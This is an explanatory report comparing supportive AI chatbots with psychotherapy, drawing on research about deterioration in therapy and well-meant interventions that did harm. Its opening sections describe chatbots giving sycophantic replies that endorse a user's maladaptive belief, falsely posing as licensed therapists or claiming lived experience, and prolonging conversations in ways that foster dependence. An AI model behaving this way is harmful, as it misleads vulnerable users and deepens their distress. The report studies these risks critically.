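# Can warm, validating AI responses cause harm the way some therapies do?

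## What is being compared when a chatbot is likened to a therapy?

Psychotherapy is the treatment of mental distress through structured conversation with a trained person. It helps many patients but leaves a minority worse off. People now bring much of the same distress to AI chatbots, programs that answer messages in ordinary language, and the companies that make them mostly try to make them friendly and supportive. Clinicians and researchers worry that this support can go wrong in ways familiar from therapy. It may soothe a person while the underlying problem continues, or reinforce a belief the person would do better to doubt. This worry is hard to judge, partly because "supportive" can mean several different things.

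### One message, three replies

A user might tell a chatbot one evening, "My friends left me out again, they all hate me." The chatbot could reply, "That sounds painful, and worse because it has happened before. I can't tell from here what your friends were thinking. What happened tonight?" It could also reply, "I'm so sorry. You're right, real friends would never do this. They obviously hate you, and you deserve better people." A colder reply might be, "Being left out does not show that they all hate you. You are overgeneralising."

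Most people would call the first two replies supportive and the last one unsupportive. They would be judging warmth, a friendly and caring manner of speaking, which has no bearing on whether a reply gets the facts right. The two warm replies tell the person very different things. "That sounds painful" is emotional validation, which tells the person that the feeling is understandable. This is true whatever the friends intended. "They obviously hate you" is endorsement, which tells the person that a belief, judgement or plan is right. Validation and endorsement are easy to confuse here because the person reports an event and interprets it in the same sentence, without naming the feeling.

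If "they all hate me" keeps this person at home and miserable, it is a maladaptive belief, meaning one that keeps distress or harmful behaviour going, even if it is partly true and the friends may really have been unkind. The agreeing reply is also sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant, because the model has only one sentence to go on. If the user had pasted in a group chat full of insults, "they were cruel to you" would still be endorsement, but not sycophantic.

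Reassurance is different again, because it can be warm without agreeing with the user. The reply "They don't hate you, I promise" contradicts the user's belief, so a test that looked only for agreement would not flag it. Any problem would start when the person comes back ten minutes later to ask whether the chatbot is sure. Reassurance-seeking means repeatedly asking for confirmation that a feared thing is not so, or that one is acceptable as a person. It is a pattern over time, so no single reply can show it. It doesn't require warmth either, since an anxious person can get the same "no" from a cold reply and come back to ask again.

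In principle, then, a chatbot can be warm without endorsing anything. Whether companies can train for warmth without also getting endorsement is an empirical question.

### What counts as harm

Rozental, Castonguay and colleagues (2018) surveyed seven specialists for *Negative effects in psychotherapy* and found no agreed vocabulary for harm in therapy. They use "negative effects" for any potentially harmful event, including symptoms that worsened for unknown reasons. That definition is too broad for a question about what chatbots cause, so it helps to distinguish three terms.

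An adverse event is any unwanted event during or after use of a treatment or product, whether or not the treatment or product caused it. If a man talks to a chatbot about his marriage every night in March and his wife moves out in April, her moving out counts as an adverse event even before anyone knows why she left.

A negative effect is an unwanted event that the treatment or product caused. For example, a chatbot might keep telling a student that she is right to avoid her friends, and she might stop seeing them as a result. Her score on an anxiety questionnaire may even improve because she no longer faces the dinners she dreaded, although she has lost her friends.

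Deterioration is a worsening of symptoms larger than measurement error, whatever its cause. Researchers often settle this with the Reliable Change Index, which compares the change in a person's score with the change that an imperfect questionnaire produces by itself:

RCI = (later score − earlier score) / (SD × √(2 × (1 − r)))

Here SD is the spread of scores in the group and r is the questionnaire's reliability, from 0 to 1. Where higher scores mean worse symptoms, a value above 1.96 counts as deterioration. With a spread of 6 points and a reliability of 0.85, the denominator is about 3.3, so a rise of 7 points passes the threshold and a rise of 4 could be noise. A woman whose depression score rises by 9 points over two months of nightly chats, during which she also loses her job, has deteriorated by this measure. The index does not show whether the chatbot contributed, and Rozental and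 colleagues point out that the same holds for a patient who gets worse during therapy.

### Who confides in chatbots

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from enormous quantities of text and builds its replies by predicting likely words. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude handle any topic. Companion chatbots such as Replika are marketed for friendship or romance, while purpose-built mental health chatbots may offer breathing exercises or support between appointments. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, noted in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20 November 2026 that the Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Staff of Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) concluded in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that a legal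 distinction between companion chatbots and general-purpose chatbots used for company is not meaningful, because the risks come from the technology and design features that both share.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, so a problem that affected one per cent of them would affect 12 million people. It is less certain how many of those users bring their distress to a chatbot, and the published figures differ widely because they are percentages of different groups. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which draws on a February 2026 survey of all US adults, found that 10 per cent ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 per cent for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts emotional-support use at 20 per cent among adults under 30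 and 2 per cent among those aged 65 and over.

About half of American adults use chatbots at all, so Pew's 10 per cent of adults is roughly a fifth of users. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported on a study of adults who use generative AI that found a higher share, nearly a third overall and almost half among those in severe psychological distress. That study also counted coping advice and other help with mental health, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* (National Academy of Medicine, 2026) reports that 22 per cent of adults have sought mental health advice from chatbots. Wei (2025), in testimony to a US House hearing, cited surveys that ranged from 25 to 50 per cent. Pew's figure is the safest for the population as a whole, but the figure for people in severe distress matters more for the question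 of harm.

About as many young Americans have asked a chatbot for emotional help as have received professional counselling. According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 per cent a year earlier, while 19.8 per cent had received counselling from a mental health professional. The survey of 1,009 people dates from November 2025, so the share using chatbots this way may well be higher now.

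### Where the comparison with therapy holds

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. In the RAND survey, 63 per cent of the young people who had sought such advice from a chatbot had told no one they had done so. Therapy is also private, and it works largely because of that privacy. But even when a patient hides therapy from the whole family, the therapist still knows.

Users also give chatbots some of the trust they would give a professional. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues, 2026), a guide for primary care doctors, warns that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice. Some products encourage this mistake. The National Academy of Medicine notes that chatbots have in some cases presented themselves as licensed nurses and therapists. The cover of *No license required*, by the consumer advocates Hengesbach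 and Winters (2026), carries lines from a "chatbot therapist", including "You can trust me" and a claim that is false of any chatbot, "I've lived pieces of this too".

Many people use chatbots repeatedly. About 43 per cent of the young users in the RAND survey sought advice at least monthly. For chatbot use of every kind, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily, including 4 per cent who do so almost constantly. A slant repeated for months by a source the person trusts and discusses with nobody is more likely to change how that person thinks than a single bad reply from a stranger, which usually fades. This is the main reason to take the comparison with therapy seriously.

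### Where it breaks down

A therapist starts by assessing the history of the problem, the risk of suicide and the diagnosis, and uses that assessment to decide which kind of comfort is safe. "They don't hate you" is probably harmless to a teenager after one bad evening, but may be a poor response to someone who has asked the same question forty times this week. A chatbot ordinarily responds to whatever the user types without such an assessment, which makes harm more likely. GAO notes that chatbots may not understand personal context and lack a professional's clinical judgement.

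Without a treatment plan, a chatbot is likely to cause less of the acute harm that treatment can cause, but more gradual harm. Therapists sometimes make patients feel worse on purpose, as when someone with an anxiety disorder gradually faces the thing they fear, and a badly chosen technique of this kind can hurt. A chat that uses no technique cannot hurt anyone in that way. But when a chat has no goal beyond the present exchange, the reply that brings relief tonight will tend to look like the right one, and nobody is checking whether the person has left the house this month.

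Constant availability is the hardest difference to judge as helpful or harmful. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists it among the attractions of chatbot companionship, and it may well protect someone who is alone at night. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes demand for chatbots partly to loneliness, too few providers and insurance that leaves many people without options. But weekly therapy appointments have the unintended benefit of leaving six days in which a patient has to sit with a fear and may discover that it passes. A chatbot removes that gap. Constant availability therefore makes harm less likely for someone in crisis with no one to call, but more likely for someone whose problem is repeatedly seeking reassurance.

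Therapy is also meant to end. A good therapist works towards the patient no longer needing sessions, and each session ends after an hour or so. Chatbots have no built-in endpoint, and JCOTS lists conversation prolongation and weak disengagement mechanisms among the design features it associates with emotional risk. The lack of an endpoint raises the odds of emotional dependence, which is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that is hard to reduce and detracts from the rest of the person's life. One small offsetting advantage is that a user can leave a bad chatbot without an awkward conversation, which many patients can't manage with a bad therapist.

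The last big difference is supervision and follow-up, though human therapy deserves less credit here than it usually gets. Rozental and colleagues report that clinicians are often poor at recognising when a patient has got worse, but they cite evidence that monitoring patients between sessions cut the rate of deterioration from 23.2 to 15.2 per cent. Ordinary chatbot users fill in no questionnaires and get no follow-up call, and JCOTS found no independent safety testing or incident reporting for commercial chatbots. Harm from a chatbot is therefore more likely to continue once it has begun. The gap is more serious because a flaw in a model reaches everyone who uses it rather than one therapist's caseload, although a company that detected the flaw could correct it for all users at once.

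### A question that a study could answer

Whether a supportive chatbot is harmful depends on what it is compared with. For a person on a waiting list, the alternative may be no help at all. Others use a chatbot in addition to care. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that the odds of seeking a chatbot's advice were 1.89 times as high among young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician as among those who had not. The same chatbot could do better than no help and worse than a counsellor.

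An average improvement can conceal harm to some users. If 95 users improve by 2 points on a distress scale and 5 get worse by 15, the group improves by a little over 1 point on average and the study reports a benefit. It is therefore more useful to ask about a specific group, such as people with health anxiety or delusional beliefs.

The result of a comparison can reverse depending on when the effects are measured. Facing a fear feels bad first and helps later, and reassurance may well do the opposite, so a study that stopped at the end of the conversation would favour reassurance even if facing the fear helped more in the long run. In the RAND survey, 92 per cent of young users called the chatbot's advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers caution that this may reflect the chatbot's flattery, and even a sincere rating made soon after a chat is weak evidence of how the user will be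 doing months later.

Comparing a warm chatbot with a cold one can't isolate the cause of any harm, because the manner, the validation and often the amount of agreement all change at once. A better test would keep the warmth constant and vary one ingredient. For example, a trial could assign adults with health anxiety to a month with either a chatbot that answers every request for reassurance or an equally warm one that acknowledges the fear but declines to repeat the answer, then compare their anxiety scores three months later. If the first group's scores are higher, the harm came from the repeated reassurance rather than the warmth. The reassuring chatbot might still be better than no chatbot at all, but testing that would require a third group.

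## How often does psychotherapy leave people worse off?

Roughly 5 to 10 per cent of adults finish psychotherapy with measurably worse symptoms than they had at the start, and some services for children report higher rates. Some of these people would have got worse anyway, so these figures don't measure how often therapy does harm. In trials of treatments for depression, people who did not receive the therapy worsened about twice as often as people who did.

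### The deterioration effect

The American psychologist Allen Bergin introduced the term "deterioration effect" in the 1960s. Several studies had found that patients did no better on average after therapy than similar people who went without it, and critics concluded that therapy had no effect. Bergin noticed that results varied more among the treated patients, probably because therapy had helped some and left others worse off, and the gains and losses cancelled out in the average.

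Bergin compared treated people with untreated people. Most later percentages come from comparing each patient only with their own score at the start of treatment. This is much easier, but it requires a rule for how much a score must change before it counts as worse.

### How much worse counts as worse

The usual rule is Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax's 1991 Reliable Change Index, described in the previous section. Calculating its denominator, the change that measurement error alone typically produces, takes two steps.

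The Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), for example, is a common distress scale with 45 questions about patients' symptoms, relationships and work over the past week. Total scores range from 0 to 180, and higher scores mean more distress. In *Presidential address* (2007), a review of a decade of research with the scale, Lambert gives its reliability as 0.93 and treats 10 points as about half a standard deviation (SD), so the SD is about 20.

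The calculation begins with the standard error of measurement, which is how far a single score typically falls from the person's true level:

SE = SD × √(1 − reliability) = 20 × √0.07 ≈ 5.3 points

The patient fills in the questionnaire twice and both scores contain error, so the difference between them contains more error than either score alone. The standard error of the difference combines the two:

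S_diff = √(2 × SE²) = √(2 × 5.3²) ≈ 7.5 points

The index is the patient's change divided by S_diff. A man who scores 70 before therapy and 88 afterwards has an index of 18 ÷ 7.5 = 2.4, which is above the threshold of 1.96, so he has deteriorated. The smallest rise that counts as deterioration is 1.96 × 7.5, or just under 15 points, and Lambert uses 14. On the Beck Depression Inventory, a shorter scale, *Does Internet-based guided self-help for depression cause harm?* uses a threshold of 7.63 points.

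The 1.96 cutoff comes from the normal curve. If a patient's true level has not changed, error alone will push the index beyond 1.96 in either direction 5 per cent of the time, and half of those cases will look like deterioration. So about 2.5 per cent of patients would count as worse even if nobody in the group had changed.

The threshold also depends on which kind of reliability the formula uses. The 0.93 measures how consistently people answer the different questions on a single occasion. Lambert also reports a reliability of about 0.84 from untreated people who took the questionnaire twice, which would raise the threshold to about 22 points. The man whose score rose by 18 would then no longer count as having deteriorated. *suddengains*, a paper about software for analysing patients' progress, notes that researchers use both kinds. Two teams could therefore report different deterioration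 rates for the same patients.

### Rates for adults and children

Lambert estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of adults in clinical trials deteriorate. Ordinary clinics seem to help fewer people than trials, which select their patients carefully and supervise their therapists closely, but they don't clearly have more patients who get worse. *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* cites data on more than 6,000 patients in routine care, of whom 56 per cent made no reliable change and 8 per cent reliably deteriorated. The rate varies with the setting. In a Swedish study that Rozental and colleagues cite, 1.8 per cent of patients deteriorated in primary care and 6.9 per cent in psychiatric care, where people tend to be more seriously ill.

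The highest rates come from children in routine care. *Simple Methods for Enhancing Patient Outcome in Routine Care* (Lambert and Lo Coco, 2013) cites deterioration in 24 per cent of 936 children at community mental health services and 14 per cent of 3,075 children treated through managed care, a form of American health insurance. These figures do not show that therapy is more dangerous for children, because neither comes with a comparison group of similar children who went untreated. A service that takes on very troubled children could have a high rate even if its treatment harmed none of them.

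### Untreated people get worse too

People often seek therapy when their lives are already going badly, and Lambert and Lo Coco accept that some arrive in a decline that treatment cannot stop. To measure therapy's effect, researchers need to know how many similar people get worse without it. Randomised trials can show this because chance alone decides who receives the therapy.

*Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 such trials. Patients in therapy were 0.39 times as likely to deteriorate as people in the control groups (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.57). For every 20 people treated, therapy prevented one deterioration. The median deterioration rate among treated patients was 4 per cent, although it was above 10 per cent in some trials.

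This result rests on few trials, which weakens it. According to the National Elf Service, a website that reviews mental health research, 289 trials were otherwise eligible, but only 18 reported deterioration rates, and only three of those met all four quality criteria. Researchers who saw many patients get worse may have been less inclined to publish their rates.

Later meta-analyses estimated the missing figures. If a trial reports its average scores and their spread, and the scores roughly follow a normal curve, one can estimate how many patients crossed the threshold. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* (Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues, 2021) did this for 40 trials. A companion study of adults, *The effects of psychotherapies for depression on response, remission, reliable change*, covered 228.

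Another meta-analysis, *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, analysed individual scores from 3,805 people. It is the closest of these studies to chatbot use because its participants worked through an online programme without a therapist.

| Treatment | Deteriorated with treatment | Deteriorated in control group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy for adults with depression | 5% | 12–13% | *The effects of psychotherapies for depression on response, remission, reliable change* |
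| Psychotherapy for young people with depression | 6% | 13% | Cuijpers and colleagues |
| Self-guided online therapy for depression | 5.8% | 9.1% | *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* |

In these comparisons, about five of every 100 depressed adults deteriorate in therapy and 12 or 13 deteriorate without it, so on balance therapy prevents seven or eight cases. Therapy could still harm some people. The totals would be the same if it made two people worse who would otherwise have been fine and kept nine or ten others from getting worse. The averages also cover ordinary treatments for depression, so they don't show that any particular method is safe, and some well-meant methods have done harm.

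Differences between therapists suggest that treatment causes some of the deterioration. Lambert describes a comparison of 71 therapists whose patients began about equally distressed. One therapist had seen more than 160 patients, of whom 19 per cent deteriorated. Another had seen more than 300, and fewer than 1 per cent did. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although patients were not randomly assigned. Lambert and Lo Coco add that, according to research reviews, therapists who contribute to a patient's decline usually do so by rejecting the patient, subtly or openly. The concern about chatbots is nearly the opposite, that they are too agreeable.

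### One in 17, or one in five?

McAleavey (2022) objected in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy* that the Reliable Change Index misses many people who get worse. A patient whose true level of depression has risen slightly will usually fall short of the threshold and be counted among the many whose change is too small to classify.

He started from the finding by Cuijpers and colleagues that 54 per cent of young people in therapy reliably improved and 6 per cent reliably deteriorated. Only one normal curve fits both percentages. Measured in units of S_diff, it has an average improvement of 2.23 and an SD of 2.70. Part of that spread is measurement error, which in these units has an SD of exactly 1. Taking the error out leaves the spread of true change:

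true SD = √(2.70² − 1²) ≈ 2.50

On a curve with an average improvement of 2.23 and a standard deviation of 2.50, 19 per cent of patients would have got worse. The same calculation gives 36 per cent for the control groups.

The 19 per cent includes people who got worse by a trivial amount, so it is not a better estimate of serious deterioration than 6 per cent. It also depends heavily on the scores following a normal curve. But by either measure, treated patients were about half as likely to get worse as untreated ones. In McAleavey's figures, true change varied slightly more among treated patients (an SD of 2.50) than among controls (2.24), which weakly matches the pattern Bergin noticed. The wider spread did not leave more treated patients worse off because they improved so much more on average.

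### What patients say

Symptom scores miss much of what patients themselves would call harm. Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues (2021), in *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, screened 5,562 adults in Germany and interviewed 244 who were in therapy or had been within the past six years. Most spoke well of therapy, and 67.7 per cent said it had improved their depressed mood. When asked how therapy had affected other parts of their lives, 13.1 per cent reported worse physical well-being, 13.1 per cent reduced ability to work, and 11.1 per cent lower vitality.

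The interviewers also used the Negative Effects Questionnaire, whose short form lists 20 unwanted events, including new symptoms, hopelessness, shame about being in treatment and dependence on the therapist. For each event, patients say whether it happened, how much of a burden it was, and whether the treatment or something else caused it. Of the patients interviewed, 83.2 per cent had experienced at least one of the events, and 56.6 per cent had experienced at least one that they attributed to treatment.

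The most common event was the return of unpleasant memories, which 57.8 per cent reported. About two thirds of that group, or roughly 40 per cent of everyone interviewed, blamed the treatment. Unpleasant feelings affected 30.3 per cent, and nearly a fifth had trouble understanding the treatment or the therapist. Few people reported becoming dependent on their therapist, but those who did commonly attributed it to the therapy.

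Painful moments can be part of therapy that helps, so a high rate of side effects doesn't mean that therapy harms more than half of its patients. Someone who sees a therapist about a violent childhood will probably have to remember some of it, and may be glad afterwards to have done so. Strauss and colleagues cite a survey in England and Wales that asked 14,587 people about lasting bad effects, and only 5.2 per cent reported any. In another study, 92.9 per cent of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder reported some side effect. Most of the difference is probably due to the questions, which covered anything from passing discomfort to lasting damage.

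Some of the German patients' answers are harder to explain as a normal part of treatment. One patient in six (16.8 per cent) felt violated by something the therapist had said, and 6.5 per cent felt the therapist had forced them to do things they did not want to do. Patients who reported more negative effects tended to describe a poorer relationship with their therapist (a moderate correlation of −0.38), but bad experiences could just as easily have damaged the relationship as resulted from it. The sample was small, about a third of the eligible people declined to take part, and many participants were recalling therapy that had ended two or three years earlier.

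### Sorting unwanted events by cause

Michael Linden, a German psychiatrist, published a scheme in 2013 for deciding which of these events are side effects. The clinician first records every unwanted event without asking why it happened, then judges whether the treatment caused it. If it did, the clinician also judges whether the therapist delivered the treatment correctly. Linden reserves the term "adverse treatment reaction", or side effect, for harm from correctly delivered treatment, and classes harm from badly delivered treatment as malpractice.

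Suppose a man with panic attacks sleeps badly for two weeks after riding a crowded train with his therapist. If he also has a newborn at home, the ride may have had nothing to do with it. If the ride did cause the bad nights, and the therapist had prepared him and he had agreed to it, the lost sleep is a side effect that future patients should be warned about, though perhaps one worth accepting. If the therapist pushed him onto the train in the first week over his objections, that is malpractice, and the therapist should be stopped.

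In the Negative Effects Questionnaire, patients judge for themselves whether treatment caused each effect. It has no questions about malpractice, so Strauss and colleagues added six on misconduct from another questionnaire. The judgement about cause is the weak point of any such scheme, because neither the man nor his therapist can observe how he would have slept if he had stayed off the train. A control group can show how often treatment causes sleepless nights, but not whether it caused his.

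### Therapists rarely see it coming

Therapists can miss deterioration even in patients they see every week. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan, Lambert and colleagues, 2005) tested whether 40 therapists, half of them trainees and half experienced, could predict which clients would get worse. By Lambert's account, the therapists knew that about 8 per cent of clients at their clinic deteriorated and knew which questionnaire would be used to measure it. Over three weeks, they made predictions for 550 clients and expected three to deteriorate. Forty did, including only one of the three they had predicted.

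The therapists correctly recognised that 16 clients were worse at a particular session than at the start of therapy, but they didn't take this as a sign of how the treatment would end. Optimism probably explains some of this. Lambert and Lo Coco report that therapists believe about 85 per cent of their clients improve, whereas the share in formal studies is closer to two thirds.

Session-by-session monitoring is meant to make up for this. The patient fills in the OQ-45 before each appointment, and a computer compares the score with the usual course of earlier patients who began at a similar level. Lambert's group built these expected courses from the records of 11,492 patients, divided into 50 bands by starting score. The therapist sees a green message if the patient is progressing as expected, a yellow one if the patient is among the 15 per cent doing worst compared with their expected course,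 and a red one if the patient is among the worst 10 per cent. Some versions add problem-solving tools that direct the therapist to likely problem areas, such as the working relationship, the patient's motivation or the need for medication.

The system flags about 88 of every 100 patients who go on to deteriorate, but only about one warning in five is correct. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, 80 of whom will deteriorate, it would issue about 350 warnings, of which about 70 would be correct. A false alarm only leads the therapist to give some extra thought to a patient who would have been all right, so the error rate matters much less than it would for a test that led straight to surgery.

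### Do the warnings prevent deterioration?

Lambert pooled five studies of patients whose scores met the criteria for a warning, whether or not their therapists received one. Without feedback, 20 per cent of these off-track patients finished therapy worse than they began. The rate was 15 per cent when therapists received the warnings and 8 per cent when they also used the problem-solving tools. Lambert and Lo Coco later analysed only patients who completed treatment and reported corresponding rates of 20, 9 and 6 per cent.

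Rozental and colleagues cite a fall from 23.2 to 15.2 per cent, and report 8.5 per cent with problem-solving tools. The fall looks like a much bigger success because their paper gives no denominator for any of these percentages. The figures are almost certainly for off-track patients, not for everyone in therapy, because they closely match Lambert's pooled figures for that group, and a starting rate of 23.2 per cent would be about three times the usual rate for adults in routine care. Off-track patients made up 11 to 33 per cent of the samples in this research, so a fall from 20 to 15 per cent among them would lower the rate for all patients by less than 2 percentage points.

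Newer evidence suggests an even smaller benefit. Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems in Treatment*, combined 30 randomised trials with 13,807 participants. Feedback improved outcomes by 0.14 standard deviations, which would be about 3 points on the OQ-45, far short of the 14 that Lambert requires for reliable change. Off-track patients gained about twice as much, 0.29 standard deviations. In the trials of Lambert's system alone, the overall effect was 0.08 standard deviations and could have been zero.

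These are average scores, and a small average gain could still come with fewer people getting worse. But the Recovery Research Institute's *Routine measurement of addiction patients’ treatment response and outcomes* describes a meta-analysis of 15 studies of the OQ system, which found that feedback did not reduce the number of patients who deteriorated. *Implementation of a routine outcome monitoring and feedback system for psychotherapy*, however, cites a broader meta-analysis in which feedback cut dropout by 20 per cent.

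The early results may have been too favourable. Most came from Lambert's own team at a university counselling centre, and the same questionnaire both triggered the warnings and measured the outcome. A therapist who knows which answers trigger a warning may concentrate on those answers. But the later trials may underestimate what monitoring could do, because many therapists in them made little use of the feedback. Two of the trials that Rognstad and colleagues reviewed found larger effects where clinics implemented the system more fully.

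## When well-meant help did harm, was warmth the cause?

Warmth was probably not the cause in most of the cases that researchers have studied closely. The damage seems to have come mainly from something the helpers did alongside being kind, such as pressing someone to relive a trauma or agreeing that a vague suspicion was a memory. The hardest case to settle is a mentoring programme in Massachusetts, whose counsellors befriended boys for years and then stopped.

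### Lilienfeld's list

The American psychologist Scott Lilienfeld published the best-known list of such treatments in *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* (2007). A treatment qualified only if independent research teams had found that it did lasting harm to clients or people close to them. A few bad weeks during treatment did not count. His list included debriefing sessions after traumatic events, grief counselling for ordinary bereavement, techniques for recovering lost memories, boot camps for badly behaved teenagers and DARE, an American school programme against drug use.

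Few of these treatments are especially warm. DARE sends a uniformed police officer into the classroom to talk about the dangers of drugs. In Scared Straight, prison inmates try to frighten teenagers out of crime by describing the horrors of prison.

Lilienfeld relied on his own reading of the research. Alex Williams and four other psychologists later checked his list more formally, extracting over 560 statistical results from more than 70 studies. According to the University of Kansas' *Study weighs evidence of psychological treatments deemed 'harmful'* (2021), they concluded that debriefing and Scared Straight probably do harm, and that the harm could be substantial if pessimistic results are chosen. There was too little data to judge boot camps. DARE probably did no harm, but there was no good evidence that it helped.

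In Scientific American's *Some Psychological Interventions Are More Harmful Than Helpful*, the team reported that fewer than 20 per cent of the statistics came with enough information to check them, and that most studies compared the treatment with no treatment. The team pointed out that this is an easy test for a treatment to pass. It is still a suitable comparison for showing harm, because a treatment that does worse than nothing has hurt people.

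Williams and his colleagues also found that grief counselling was unlikely to do harm and may well help. This finding matters more here than the one on boot camps, because grief counselling is the treatment on the list most like sympathetic listening. The claim that it did harm came largely from a doctoral dissertation by Barry Fortner, who estimated that about 38 per cent of bereaved clients would have done better without it. He inferred this from the spread of scores in the treated and untreated groups, much as Bergin had done for psychotherapy in general, and did not observe these clients getting worse.

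Larson and Hoyt (2007), in *What has become of grief counseling?*, pointed out that neither the analysis nor its findings had been peer reviewed. They also objected that the method ignored sampling error, even though chance alone will make the spread of scores differ between two small groups. Fortner then told Larson that the formula printed in the dissertation had a sign reversed.

Bonanno and Lilienfeld (2008), in *Let's Be Realistic*, accepted the point about peer review but remained worried. In two studies of grief counselling that included social activities, clients did worse than controls by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Three of the four meta-analyses of grief counselling put its average benefit below 0.15, and the fourth put it at 0.43. Bonanno and Lilienfeld think this is because most mourners do not need treatment. About half show little grief or depression even in the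 first months, and only 10 to 15 per cent have extreme reactions. Among people who seek help for their grief, counselling works about as well as other therapy. Most of the others probably do not need a kind counsellor, but would probably not be harmed by one.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The best evidence that friendly help can do harm comes from a programme to prevent delinquency in two cities near Boston. Its founder, the Harvard physician Richard Cabot, believed that boys would stay out of trouble if they had a good adult friend, an approach the programme called "directed friendship". According to *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022), staff paired boys who were alike in age, intelligence, home life and many other respects, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would have a counsellor and which would receive no special services. Wartime shortages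 forced the programme to shrink in 1942, which left 253 pairs.

The boys were typically about ten when the programme began in 1939. Each boy's counsellor was supposed to form a close relationship with him and help his family. McCord (1981) reports visits about twice a month for five and a half years. Counsellors took the boys on trips, played games with them and tutored them in reading and arithmetic. It is hard to think of a large trial that has offered children more sustained friendliness.

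The friendship did not prevent crime. Three years after the programme ended, 96 of the original treated boys and 92 of the controls had appeared in court. By 1956, in the smaller sample, 107 treated men and 95 controls had convictions for serious crimes. Chance could easily explain either difference.

The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again in the late 1970s, about 30 years after the programme ended, and found worse results. The treated men were more likely than the controls to show signs of alcoholism and mental illness, to have a stress-related condition such as high blood pressure, and to have died before 35. They also had less prestigious jobs and enjoyed them less. In *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (1978), McCord reported that 78 per cent of treated men with a criminal record had committed more than one crime, compared with 67 per cent of controls with a record.

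The programme may not have caused all of this. Welsh and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 characteristics recorded at the start, which found that the control boys were slightly better off on 19. A boy from a chaotic home tends to look worse on several of these at once, so a small chance imbalance between the groups could produce this pattern. The treated boys' small disadvantages at the start might explain part of the gap in middle age. The difference in early deaths also faded. When Welsh and colleagues followed the men up to the age of 90, they found no reliable difference in how long the two groups lived.

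Still, the harm appeared in several areas of life, and McCord found more of it among boys who had received longer and more intensive help. This pattern makes chance a less plausible explanation, but it doesn't rule out that counsellors spent more time with boys who were already heading for trouble.

### Friendship or summer camp?

McCord first suspected that the boys' relationships with their counsellors had caused the harm. The boys may have come to depend on help that ended abruptly in 1945. Or the counsellors may have raised hopes that ordinary life in a poor neighbourhood could not meet, and McCord found some support for this second explanation. If she was right, the counsellors' warmth contributed to the harm, because a boy without such a friend would have had less to be disappointed about.

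She later found a different explanation in the records. Counsellors had sent some of the boys to summer camps, and much of the harm was among these boys. When a boy had gone more than once, he was about ten times as likely to have turned out worse than his untreated match as to have turned out better. The camps gave the boys long stretches of unstructured time together, when they could impress one another with talk of breaking rules.

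Counsellors chose which boys went to camp, and they might well have sent the boys they were worried about. In that case, going to camp was a sign of risk rather than a cause of crime, as McCord and her colleagues acknowledged. The camps still seem a better explanation than the counsellors' friendship, because all the treated boys had counsellors, yet much of the harm was limited to those who went to camp. Losing a counsellor is harder to rule out as a cause, and it is the part of the study most relevant to people who grow attached to a chatbot.

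### Approving laughter

The idea that boys make one another's behavior worse came from Thomas Dishion, a psychologist in Oregon. For *Deviancy Training in Male Adolescent Friendships* (1996), Dishion, Spracklen and colleagues filmed boys of 13 or 14 talking with a friend for 25 minutes, then coded what each boy talked about and how his friend reacted. When both boys had a record of delinquency, they tended to laugh at talk of stealing, drugs or trouble at school. Pairs with no such record laughed at other things and reacted little to talk of breaking rules.

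Boys whose friends rewarded rule-breaking talk with laughter got into more trouble over the next two years, even after the researchers allowed for how delinquent the boys had been at the start. Dishion called this process "deviancy training". Friendliness alone cannot explain the difference, because pairs who didn't reward rule-breaking talk also laughed and enjoyed each other's company. The difference depended on which behaviour was rewarded with laughter. In this report's terms, the laughter was a form of endorsement, though much less explicit than "you're right".

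Dishion and his colleague David Andrews had already seen something similar in an experiment that randomly assigned 119 young adolescents at risk of serious problems to different versions of a prevention programme. Some met in groups, where adult leaders taught them self-control and how to set goals. *3-Year Iatrogenic Effects Associated With Aggregating High-Risk Adolescents* reports that the groups led to more smoking and more delinquency at school over three years. Those who were least delinquent at the start were especially affected, as one would expect if they were learning from the others.

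Neither study is conclusive. The researchers did not control whose friend laughed in the filmed conversations, and boys already drifting towards crime may choose friends who find it funny. The experiment tested the effect of putting adolescents in groups, but it couldn't show whether laughter or approval caused that effect. In *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, Weiss, Caron and colleagues also doubt that an hour or so a week in a supervised group can matter much when teenagers spend far more time with friends outside it. Their review of trials found little sign that group treatment generally makes antisocial teenagers worse. Deviancy training probably happens between friends, but it is less certain that treatment groups often cause it.

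### Debriefing after trauma

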